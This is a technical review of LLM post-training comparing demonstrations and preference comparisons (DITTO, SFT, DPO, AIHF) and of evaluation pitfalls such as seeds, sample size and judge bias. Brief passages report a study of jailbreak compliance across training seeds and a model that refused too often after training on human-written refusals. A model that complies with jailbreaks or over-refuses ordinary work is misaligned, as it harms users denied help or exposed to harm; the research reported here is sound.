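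Adding computation raised the win rate more than adding demonstrations did. Going from one demonstration to seven raised it by 15 per cent of its starting value, with most of the gain coming from the first three. Going from two model answers per demonstration to ten raised it by 21 per cent, and going from one round to four raised it by 31.5 per cent, though more than six rounds made the model worse.

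The method depends on a starting model that already follows instructions. Shaikh and colleagues also tried SFT and prompting with the pretrained version of Mistral, in case the chat model's polished style was hurting those methods' results. They won only 10.4 and 9.4 per cent of the time against DITTO, probably because a handful of examples can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like one person. This fits the budget study, where models needed about 1,000 demonstrations to learn an unfamiliar format. Shaikh and colleagues did not run DITTO from the pretrained model, so we can't tell whether its extra comparisons would have helped.

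DITTO takes about 15 minutes to train on seven demonstrations, compared with two minutes for SFT. It can also damage other skills. For one student, the trained model's score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Shaikh and colleagues restored the original score by switching off the LoRA weights for programming tasks.

### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

To compare the two kinds of feedback directly, one member of the team wrote four short emails and labelled 500 pairs of model answers. Two of the emails told lab mates about a trip for ice cream, and two announced that there would be no seminar. DITTO trained on the four emails, while ordinary DPO trained on up to 500 of the comparisons.

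Even 500 comparisons brought no improvement when the pairs came from the untuned model. DPO came closer to DITTO when the pairs came from a model first trained with SFT on the four emails, but it still did not match DITTO with 500 comparisons. For this person, one demonstration was therefore worth more than 125 comparisons. At 20 seconds each, 500 comparisons would take nearly three hours.

Comparing the untuned model's answers failed because neither answer resembled what the person wanted. One demonstration opens by promising "EYE SCREAM", while Mistral writes polite, conventional emails. A rater can pick the better of two conventional emails, but DPO then learns only to prefer one conventional email to another. The Atari agents had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where no clip showed useful play for a judge to reward.

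If one answer in 10,000 from the untuned model has the right style, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that 500 pairs will include even one such answer. If SFT on the demonstrations raises the share to one in ten, about 90 of the 500 pairs will contain one answer in the right style and one in the wrong style, and the labels will start to provide useful information.

Comparisons are also a slow way to describe a style. A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit of information. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.25, a 100-token email carries 200 bits. Most of those bits concern the email's content, but some concern tone, length and layout, which the writer doesn't have to describe.

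It is uncertain how many comparisons one demonstration can replace. The same person supplied the demonstrations and the labels, and wrote in a style very different from Mistral's. Someone who writes conventional emails would probably gain less from demonstrations. Each win rate came from only 20 pairs, so a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 points. DITTO also had an advantage unrelated to the type of data, because it kept generating new answers while the DPO runs used a fixed set. In the ablation, removing that advantage lowered DITTO's win rate by almost 13 points.

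### When a few comparisons are enough

Later studies found that a few comparisons can work well if the model has already learned how people's tastes differ. *FSPO* (2025) first trains a model on many simulated users so that it can infer a new user's taste from a few labelled pairs in its prompt. With eight comparisons per user, it scored 80.4 and 73.6 on two tests, while SFT on the same examples scored 65.6 and 70.7.

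*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns a set of reward features in advance, so a new user's comparisons only have to determine how much weight to give each feature. Its 28 volunteers each labelled 15 pairs of answers. On another 15 pairs, they preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 57.4 to 76.6). Fifteen comparisons were enough because much of the information about taste came from the earlier synthetic data.

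Some people's tastes are also easier to learn than others'. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) trained separate models for personas of famous people. The Halle Berry model beat its baseline with fewer than 20 comparisons, while the Donald Trump model needed 60.

*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) compared DITTO with FSPO using 20 examples per user, and DITTO did worse than the untuned model. With Llama 3.2 3B on a chatbot dataset, the reward model scores were 0.72 for the untuned model, 0.55 for DITTO and 0.78 for FSPO. With Qwen2.5 3B on UltraFeedback, they were 0.37, 0.31 and 0.38. But the users were artificial, each made from a random selection of chatbot conversations and a set of weights for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. The examples therefore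 had no consistent personal style for DITTO to learn, and the test measured how well the models balanced general qualities rather than how closely they matched someone's writing.

Demonstrations did better in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, which trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10 to 100 examples of behaviour in Arab countries. All the methods beat the untuned model on multiple-choice questions about local norms, and SFT and DITTO beat DPO. Unlike in the exchange-rate experiment, DPO's pairs contained the desired behaviour, so a lack of good answers can't explain the result, but the training settings might. In the study's main runs, DPO used one-twentieth of SFT's learning rate and made three passes over the data in batches of 16. If the small runs used the same settings, DPO took only about 19 steps on 100 pairs. The study also targeted a country's shared norms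 rather than one person's taste.

DPO outperformed SFT in *GRAVITY* (2025), which personalised Llama 3.1 8B using data on users' interests, values and personality. The SFT examples came from the preferred answers in the same pairs, so the result shows the value of keeping the rejected answers but doesn't test examples that people write themselves.

### Nobody has run the combined arm

None of these studies compares training on a few demonstrations, on a few comparisons from the same person, and on both together. Shaikh and colleagues came closest when they trained on four emails with SFT and then on up to 500 comparisons with DPO. DITTO matched or beat this at every number of comparisons without using any itself. But SFT is the weaker way of using demonstrations, so the result doesn't show whether comparisons would add anything to DITTO.

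*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) combines several signals from a user's correction of a draft. The corrected text is a demonstration, the pair of texts is a comparison, and the amount of editing is a quantity the model can learn to reduce. Copying the corrected text works well when users fix a draft completely, but the comparison is more reliable when they fix only the worst parts, because it requires only that the edit improved the draft.

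Misra and colleagues trained a separate model on each signal and another on a loss that added an SFT term to DPO. A selection rule chose among the models according to how much editing their drafts still needed. This approach beat training on any one signal, but the experiments used simulated users and a moderately large set of edits, so they don't establish what happens with four examples.

The missing experiment would take little extra work. DITTO already trains on a pool of comparisons, so a person's own labels could be added without changing the loss. The labelled pairs should come from the DITTO-trained model, whose answers are close enough to the person's style for the labels to be informative. A fair test would have the person label 20 pairs in one arm and spend the same amount of time writing another demonstration or two in the other. Participants in DITTO's user study could also make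 their demonstrations by editing a GPT-4 draft. Many of the emails therefore came with a comparison between the draft and the finished version, which DITTO did not use.

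## Poor or mismatched demonstrations

The four emails in the DITTO experiment were good demonstrations by definition, because the person who wrote them also decided what a good email was. Developers seldom have that guarantee. The people writing their demonstrations may be careless or less skilled than the model, or may write in a way the model never would. Very few experiments on combined training vary these factors, so most of the evidence comes from studies that changed only the demonstrations or only the comparisons.

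### Two experiments with graded quality

Li and colleagues tested AIHF, which fits one reward to both kinds of data, on two tasks where they could sort the data by quality. In the first, a language model completes film reviews, and a classifier scores how positive the completions are. They trained a model against the classifier, saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and ran every checkpoint on the same prompts. The high-scoring completions became demonstrations, and the low- and medium-scoring ones became comparisons. With 3,000 demonstrations and 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons, AIHF scored higher than the baselines at almost every distance from the reference model.

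The other task used three simulated robots that learn to move forward. Li and colleagues again took the demonstrations from the best checkpoints and the comparisons from worse ones. They used 10,000 demonstrations, 20,000 comparisons and three runs per robot. The table gives the average true score of each kind of data.

| Robot | Worse run in a comparison | Better run in a comparison | Demonstration | Demonstration's lead over the better run |
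|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,345 | 3,025 | 3,560 | 18% |
| HalfCheetah | 7,226 | 9,434 | 11,635 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 5,092 | 5,453 | 7% |

RLHF started from a copy of the demonstrator and failed to improve on it, while AIHF started from random movement and ended up performing better. This is unsurprising because the comparisons contain no behaviour as good as the demonstrations, so a reward fitted only to the comparisons gives little guidance to a robot that already imitates the demonstrator. AIHF's reward was also fitted to the demonstrations, so it covered the best behaviour.

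Both experiments therefore test only the case that favours demonstrations. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for the film reviews, where they expect gains from few comparisons "as long as the demonstration data is high quality enough". The reverse test could use the same saved checkpoints, taking demonstrations from the low-scoring ones and comparisons from the medium- and high-scoring ones. RLHF would then start by imitating poor demonstrations but learn a reward that separates good behaviour from mediocre, while AIHF's reward would also have to favour the poor demonstrations. The closest existing evidence is from the Atari game Enduro, where agents that learned from judgements alone outscored those that also had demonstrations from a weaker expert.

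### How bad demonstrations do harm

If the model already writes better answers than its demonstrators, SFT moves it towards worse ones. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* acknowledges that the demonstrations also limit how good SPIN can make a model, since SPIN's training converges only when the model matches them.

A shared reward also does harm because AIHF's demonstration term raises the demonstration's score and lowers the score of the model's own answer at each update, even when the model's answer is better. Only the raters' comparisons can counteract this.

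Suppose a developer has 1,000 demonstrations, one per prompt, and the model already writes the better answer on 40 per cent of the prompts. If the developer creates synthetic comparisons by ranking every demonstration above the model's answer, 400 of the 1,000 comparisons will have the wrong label. Adding 1,000 correctly labelled comparisons from raters lowers the share of wrong labels to 20 per cent.

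The damage depends on where the 400 errors fall, meaning the pairs in which the demonstration is labelled better but is actually worse. If they are scattered at random, the reward model correctly learns that answers like the demonstrations are usually better, but it becomes too confident because the demonstration is labelled better in all 1,000 pairs instead of 600. If the errors all fall on programming prompts, the reward model learns the wrong preference for programming, and the language model then learns to write worse code.

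The errors also multiply as training succeeds. Once the model writes the better answer on 70 per cent of prompts, a fresh set of 1,000 synthetic pairs has 700 wrong labels. Suppose that raters compare the same two sorts of answer, that they prefer the demonstrations 30 per cent of the time, and that the reward model gives each sort a single score. With $n$ raters' comparisons in the pool, the reward model estimates the demonstrations' chance of winning as

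$$\frac{1000+0.3n}{1000+n}.$$

This falls below one half only when $n$ exceeds 2,500, so the developer would have to buy more than 2,500 comparisons just to cancel 1,000 free ones. Refreshing the model's answers every round normally keeps the reward model up to date, but it makes this problem worse once the model outperforms the demonstrator.

### Weak answers as demonstrations and in comparisons

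Weak answers can still be useful when raters or a simple rule can identify the better of two. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues removed every answer from UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They trained two Llama models on the remaining answers, using either SFT on the better answer in each pair or DPO on both. The scores are averages over eight tests.

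| Starting model | Before training | SFT on the better answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that helps explain the difference. If the preferred answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

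$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, DPO multiplies the model's odds of showing a habit by the ratio of the habit's odds in the preferred answers to its odds in the rejected ones. Suppose that a good habit, such as checking the result, appears in 30 per cent of the preferred answers, 20 per cent of the rejected ones and 60 per cent of the model's own. SFT on the preferred answers would cut the model's rate to 30 per cent, while DPO would multiply its odds of 1.5 by 1.71 and raise the rate to 72 per cent. If the preferred answers were demonstrations and the rejected ones were the model's own, DPO would also lower the rate to 30 per cent.

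A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the change and can make the model overshoot, as with SPIN. Geng and colleagues saw a similar effect in a deliberately simple test. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Weak comparisons can teach a model which direction to change in without teaching it how far to go.

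Geng and colleagues also tested what amounted to synthetic comparisons with a weak demonstrator. They paired Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 50,000 prompts with those of its 3B sibling. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. This loss was small, perhaps because the two models' answers were often similar. The 8B model lost far more, 7.8 points, when trained to copy weak answers from UltraFeedback.

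At a larger scale, preference pairs from weak models worked as well as pairs from much stronger ones. Geng and colleagues started from the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven tests. DPO on Tülu 3's own preference pairs, with answers from much larger models, raised the average to 63.0. DPO on pairs that ranked a 3B Qwen model's answers above a 1.5B model's raised it to 63.4. Even pairs that ranked the 1.5B model, which averaged 45.8, above a 0.5B model raised it to 59.3. GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's answer was better in only 80.5 per cent of pairs, yet relabelling the pairs with its judgements brought no improvement on average. Scattered label errors therefore did little harm when most labels were right.

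Comparisons between stronger models' answers sometimes hurt the Tülu model, which got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72B Qwen model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B version. During training, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of answers that were better than anything the model would write. All these Tülu runs started from a model that had already learned from strong demonstrations, so they show that weak comparisons can add to good demonstrations, but not that they can replace them.

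Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu checkpoint and concluded that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt by quality, then trained on different pairs of these answers. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the worst answer was always the rejected one, improving the preferred answer from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best answer was always preferred, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer was rejected. Better preferred answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between the two answers was nearly constant, while widening the gap by changing only the rejected answers added 0.8 to 1.4.

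The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Tülu model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval before DPO, so DPO with even Pan and colleagues' poorest preferred answers doubled its score. Geng and colleagues also found that gains shrank when the preferred answers were much worse than the starting model's. The studies disagree mainly about whether improving the preferred answers beyond that level brings further gains. Their measures also differ, since AlpacaEval tests only chat, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged over tests that include mathematics, code and factual knowledge. Poor pairs could also do damage that a chat score doesn't measure. On a second set of prompts, Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs raised AlpacaEval to 15.2 but lowered IFEval from 74.3 to 66.5.

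Another of their experiments tested synthetic comparisons that ranked fixed high-quality answers above the model's current ones. The resulting model scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the same high-quality answers. On the second set of prompts, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. This form of training behaves almost like SFT, so it depends about as much on the demonstrator's quality.

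### Demonstrations unlike the model's own answers

A demonstration can be good and still unsuitable for the model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of answers for safety training. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion weights, first with SFT on general and safety data, then with DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. Only the source of the answers changed. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests and measured how often its reply was fully harmful.

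| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset answer that a rater chose | Dataset answer that the rater rejected | 27% | 25.7% |
| Dataset answer that a rater chose | Model's own answer | 64% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own answer | 56% | 53.8% |
| Model's own best answer | Model's own worst answer | 16% | 14.3% |

The first two rows use the same preferred answers. Replacing the rejected answers with the model's own, which made the comparisons synthetic instead of rater-made, more than doubled the rate of harmful replies. Scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

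Wrong labels may explain part of the second row, since a safety-trained model may write safer answers than the better of two from the dataset. They are less likely to explain the third, because GPT-4o usually refuses such requests. Wang and colleagues blame differences in style. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps. The model could reduce the loss by learning GPT-4o's style without learning when to refuse. Sun and van der Schaar had avoided ranking GPT-4's answers directly for the same reason. Matching the answers' lengths, cleaning up their formatting and matching their relevance to the prompt did not fix the problem, so the cue must be subtler than these. Wang and colleagues give no harmful-reply rate for the models before DPO, so we can't tell from the table whether the synthetic pairs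 made them less safe or just didn't make them safer.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a similar problem with human-written refusals, to which the model assigned very low probability. Using them as preferred answers made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. The developers avoided both effects by instructing the model to refuse and using its own refusals as the preferred answers. The report gives no figures for the comparison.

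The same idea can help SFT. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) gathered answers to each prompt from several models and kept the one that the model in training found most probable. SFT on these answers beat SFT on the strongest model's answers by up to 13.8 points, averaged across tests. On Tülu 3's data, the method beat Tülu 3's own SFT model by 3.5 per cent with a third of the examples. A developer with several candidate demonstrations for each prompt can apply this check before training, since it needs only the model's probabilities. But a probable answer may be wrong, so the check should follow a quality filter.

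Demonstrations can also be poor because they omit the reasoning that leads to the answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with SFT, then with reinforcement learning on limited or unreliable rewards. The model learned substantially from those rewards only if the demonstrations included the reasoning. Demonstrations with only the final answer were not enough, even after extra pretraining on the subject.

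### Good demonstrations that clash

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, found that mixing two sets of demonstrations was harmful, even though each set worked well alone. One set had 1,000 problems with step-by-step solutions, such as finding a gas molecule's energy from its temperature. The other reversed the same problems, such as finding the temperature from the energy. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote the solutions in both sets.

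They ran SFT on each set and on mixtures of the sets, starting from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and then ran DPO on some of the resulting models. Each DPO pair ranked the correct solution to a problem above the solution to its reversed version. Each score is the average of three math and science tests.

| SFT demonstrations | Model | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 forward | 7B | 42.6% | 40.3% |
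| 1,000 reversed | 7B | 46.6% | 43.8% |
| 500 of each | 7B | 40.3% | – |
| 1,000 of each | 7B | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| 1,000 forward | 14B | 50.6% | – |
| 1,000 reversed | 14B | 57.4% | – |
| 1,000 of each | 14B | 53.6% | 55.9% |

With 1,000 training examples in each case, the 7B model did worse when trained on the mixture than on either set alone. Doubling the size of the mixture lowered its score further. DPO recovered 7.1 points but still left it eight points below SFT on the reversed problems alone. The mixture did less harm to the 14B model, which scored between its results on the two single sets.

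In the mixed rows, DPO raised the score after SFT because it partly repaired damage caused by the SFT data. After SFT on either single set, the same DPO pairs lowered the score. A paper that compared only the last two columns of the mixed rows would report only that combining SFT with DPO helped.

Deng and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the correct solution and the reversed one. After mixed SFT, the correct solution's log-probability was only 0.05 to 0.1 per token higher. DPO widened this margin slightly, mostly by making the reversed solution less probable, and much of the lost probability went to irrelevant text. Their DPO pairs may have been too easy for the model to learn much from, because the rejected solution answers a different question.

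Small tests make some of these differences uncertain. AIME, one of the three, has 30 problems, so one problem changes the three-test average by about a point. The 14B model's average rose after DPO only because it solved three more AIME problems, and its scores on the other two tests fell. The 7B model's drop after mixed SFT is more reliable, since its score on a 500-problem mathematics test fell from 77.0 to 56.0 per cent.

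The demonstrator's strength mattered less than the mismatch. When Deng and colleagues used a smaller Gemini model instead of DeepSeek-R1 to write the forward solutions, the average fell by only 1.2 points for the 7B model and 1.7 points for the 14B model.

### Can a later stage repair an earlier one?

Preference training can undo the effects of bad demonstrations only if it can move the model far enough from its starting point. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Yang Liu and colleagues used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. With SFT, they produced eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from almost always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. They then trained each version again on data with varying shares of the two groups' answers.

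A second round of SFT erased the starting preference. Every version returned to neutral when the new data were between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. With GRPO, some versions did not return to neutral on any mixture of data.

The losses explain the difference between SFT and DPO. Suppose that a share $p$ of the new data favours answer A over answer B. SFT is at its minimum when the model gives A with probability $p$, wherever it started. DPO is at its minimum when

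$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With balanced data the last term is zero, so the model keeps whatever preference the reference model had. If SFT taught the model to give A 90 per cent of the time, the data must favour B 90 per cent of the time to return it to neutral with $\beta=1$, or 55 per cent of the time with $\beta=0.1$ if training runs to convergence.

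Preference training can repair a fault learned from demonstrations only if the preferred and rejected answers differ in that fault, and in ordinary comparisons they may not. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT set those stances early. In one run, SFT on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. DPO on UltraFeedback then moved no stance by more than 0.13 on the three topics reported, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions. Preference training did change the stances when it used pairs built so that the two answers clearly disagreed.

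A later round of preference training can also preserve the effects of an earlier one. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models with DPO to use software tools safely, then with DPO again to be more helpful. On average, the models kept 84 per cent of the safety gain. The second round used the safety-trained model as its reference, so the penalty for moving away from the reference protected the earlier training.

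SFT can weaken the effects of earlier preference training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that DPO on 10,000 safety prompts made models safer than SFT did, but further SFT noticeably eroded the gain. A developer who discovers bad demonstrations after preference training should therefore run corrective SFT and then repeat the preference training.

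## Whether a gain survives a change of evaluation

Many published gains from combined training are only a few points on one test, with one training run per condition and one model as judge. Chance, the judge's bias or the choice of test can each produce a gain of that size. A reader can check for these starting with the easiest method, arithmetic on the published table, and ending with new training runs.

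### Count the prompts

A win rate is an average over a sample of prompts, and another sample would give another figure. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

$$m=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When the rate is near 50 per cent, 500 prompts give a margin of 4.4 points either way, so a reported 53 per cent is compatible with a true rate of 49. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so a margin of 2 points takes about 2,400 prompts and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,600. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts by default. That gives a margin of 3.5 points.

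Many tables give each arm's win rate against a shared opponent. The difference between two arms then includes the sampling errors of both win rates, and at 500 prompts its margin of error grows to about 6.2 points if those errors are independent. The true margin is usually smaller because both arms answer the same prompts, but few papers publish the prompt-by-prompt results needed to calculate it. Comparing the two arms' answers directly avoids the problem.

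How ties are counted changes the win rate but not the strength of the evidence. If a model wins 120 of 500 contests, loses 80 and ties 300, dropping the ties gives a win rate of 60 per cent, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Counting each tie as half a win gives 54 per cent, with a margin of 2.7. The lead over 50 per cent is about one and a half times the margin in both cases, so the evidence is equally strong, although 60 per cent looks more impressive. With few decided contests, dropping ties can be badly misleading. In the comparison where SFT followed by DPO won 12 per cent of 50 prompts and SFT alone won 10, dropping ties would give the combination a win rate of 54.5 per cent, based on six wins and five losses, with a margin of 29 points.

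### Repeat the training

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. The margins above treat the trained model as fixed, so they don't include how much the results would vary with a different seed.

Reported differences between seeds vary widely. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of SimPO, a variant of DPO, had a standard deviation of 1.4. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), Xiaoyi Li trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Three DPO runs of the model with 1.5 billion weights had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but a separate set of five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3. Two DPO runs of the model with 3 billion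 weights, which differed only in their seed, scored 16.5 and 12.4 per cent.

DPO can be more stable than SFT. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* repeated its training paths with three seeds, and DPO's results varied less than SFT's on the main measure of agreement for all three starting models.

If the scores of single runs in each arm have standard deviation $s$, and each arm has $k$ runs, the standard error of the lead is $s\sqrt{2/k}$. With three runs per arm, a lead has to exceed about 1.4 points to be convincing when $s$ is 0.6, and about 4.5 points when $s$ is 2. A two-point lead from single runs is weak evidence unless $s$ is known to be small.

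If the reported spread across seeds is exactly zero, the runs may not be independent. Xiaoyi Li at first got 51.18 per cent for DPO with three different seeds, because the data shuffler ignored the seed and used zero every time. After the fix, DPO averaged 49.1 per cent and SFT 54.4, so SFT's lead grew from 3.5 points to 5.3. The fault came from a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used library, so other studies may have it too.

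Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of seeds on a much larger scale. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes, each with a different seed. They then gave each of the 75 models, which had 1 billion weights, the same SFT and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the 150 final models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier marked the refusals.

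For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the rates at which the two complied with each prompt, after correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
| Data recipe (the pretraining seed differs) | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two pretraining runs on the same data differed almost as much as runs on different data. Even repeating a pretraining run with its original seed did not reproduce the model, apparently because of small differences in how the processors calculate. The most effective of 91 jailbreak wordings was the same for both models in 67 per cent of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27 per cent of pairs that differed in pretraining seed.

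The recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variance between models in the overall rate of compliance, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for its recipe by 3.4 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23 per cent of the time.

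The arms of an ablation normally start from the same pretrained model, so pretraining seeds can't explain a gap between them, though the same ablation on another pretrained model might give a different answer. The post-training seed does affect the gap. Judging by the figures above, the order of the examples alone moves a model's compliance rate by about 2 points. Those figures come from small models, a single post-training recipe and a safety measure, so the effect may differ in size for larger models or for helpfulness.

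### Change the judge

Most chat evaluations use a language model or a reward model as judge, and these judges have biases. The best documented is a preference for longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken dialogue, measured this bias at 17.3 per cent for language-model judges and 12.9 per cent for people. If human choice is the standard, only the 4.4-point difference is the judge's error. The order of the answers also affects judgements. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the answer shown first by 4.7 per cent. Careful studies therefore show the judge each pair in both orders.

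Length bias matters for combined training because DPO often lengthens answers and SFT often doesn't. *BA-DPO* (2026) tries to remove such biases from preference training. In its tests, DPO lengthened a smaller model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens. For an 8-billion-weight model, the reward model used as judge ranked the methods in exact order of answer length, with scores from 4.9 for the SFT model to 6.7 for the method with the longest answers. DPO scored 6.5, and the new method, whose answers were shorter, scored 6.1. The new method could have scored lower than DPO because its answers were worse or just because they were shorter, and we can't tell which from the judge's scores.

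AlpacaEval 2 tries to correct for length with a regression, which *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adopts. It models the probability $q$ that the judge prefers model $m$ to a baseline $b$ as

$$q=\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh(\Delta)+\psi_x\big),$$

where $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the difference in ability, $\Delta$ the scaled difference in length and $\psi_x$ a term for the difficulty of the prompt. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so each extra word counts for less as an answer grows. The length-controlled win rate is the model's prediction with $\Delta=0$. Suppose that a model wins 60 per cent of typical contests, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside $\sigma$, and that 0.5 of this comes from length. Removing the length term leaves −0.09, or a win rate of about 48 per cent.

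The length correction can lower a model's place in a ranking. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a model trained with DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than expected, probably because GPT-4o's labels favoured longer answers. The model wrote about 200 characters more per answer than one trained on pairs labelled by a simple rule about model size, and the length correction penalised it. But the regression doesn't measure whether the extra length was useful, so the correction can also lower the scores of better answers.

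A judge can also favour short answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge preferred the shorter answer in 68 per cent of one set of pairs. DPO on 240 pairs cut the median answer to 75 characters. Adding an SFT term with a weight of 0.1 brought the median back to 156, and the combined model won 77 per cent of blind comparisons, with an interval from 60 to 92. It won 11 of the 16 comparisons (69 per cent) in which the answers differed by no more than 100 characters. The researchers caught the length problem because they had fixed an acceptable range of lengths in advance, and the DPO model failed this check before any person rated its answers.

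Style also misleads judges. RM-Bench tests this with pairs of answers in which either the better or the worse one may have the more elaborate style. When Xu and colleagues were choosing a judge for Apertus 1.5, Qwen3-235B picked the better answer 88.5 per cent of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style and 67.9 per cent when the worse one did. The newer and much smaller Qwen3.6-27B scored 85.4 and 80.9 per cent, a gap of 4.5 points compared with about 21.

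A model acting as judge may also prefer its own writing. Qwen3-235B judged Apertus 1.5's offline comparisons and was also one of the 24 models that wrote answers for them. Its own answers made up 21.6 per cent of the preferred ones, while a newer Qwen model, which it scored slightly higher on average, supplied only 16.2 per cent. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but so could other causes, and Xu and colleagues say they can't rule the effect out.

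Changing the judge can move scores by more than many published gains. Xu and colleagues scored the finished Apertus models on AlpacaEval with two judges. The 8B model scored 47.2 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B as judge and 42.7 with GPT-4.1, and the 70B model scored 67.2 and 59.4. They warn that scores from their DPO sweeps are comparable only within a table, partly because the sweeps used different judges from the stage-by-stage results. A reader who compared an SFT score from the GPT-4.1 table with a combined score from the Llama table could mistake a difference of 4 to 8 points between judges for a gain from training.

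The order of the models can change too. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the 8B Apertus model rose from 18.9 after SFT to 33.6 after RL and DPO, with GPT-4.1 as judge. On the second version of the test, with o3-mini as judge, the SFT model scored 2.3 and the later model 2.1. The prompts changed along with the judge, and scores this close to zero leave little room for differences, so the reversal is weak evidence, but the 15-point gain did not reappear. The 70B model kept its lead over the SFT model on both versions.

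Researchers usually justify a judge by showing that it agrees with people. *Critique-Post-Edit* compared five judges with human raters and found Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.71. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both verdicts are equally common, these values mean that judge and rater agree on 81 to 86 per cent of pairs. The remaining disagreements do little harm if they favour neither arm, but they can decide a comparison if they all favour the arm with longer answers.

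A judge can also get the level of a score wrong but the differences right. In the jailbreak study, the classifier that marked refusals gave an average compliance rate of 52.8 per cent, which an audit against human labels lowered to 27.8. On four models that Chang and colleagues labelled by hand, models from the same pretraining run still agreed with each other more than models from different runs. A small set of human labels, split across the arms, can therefore show whether the lead depends on the judge.

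### Change the measure

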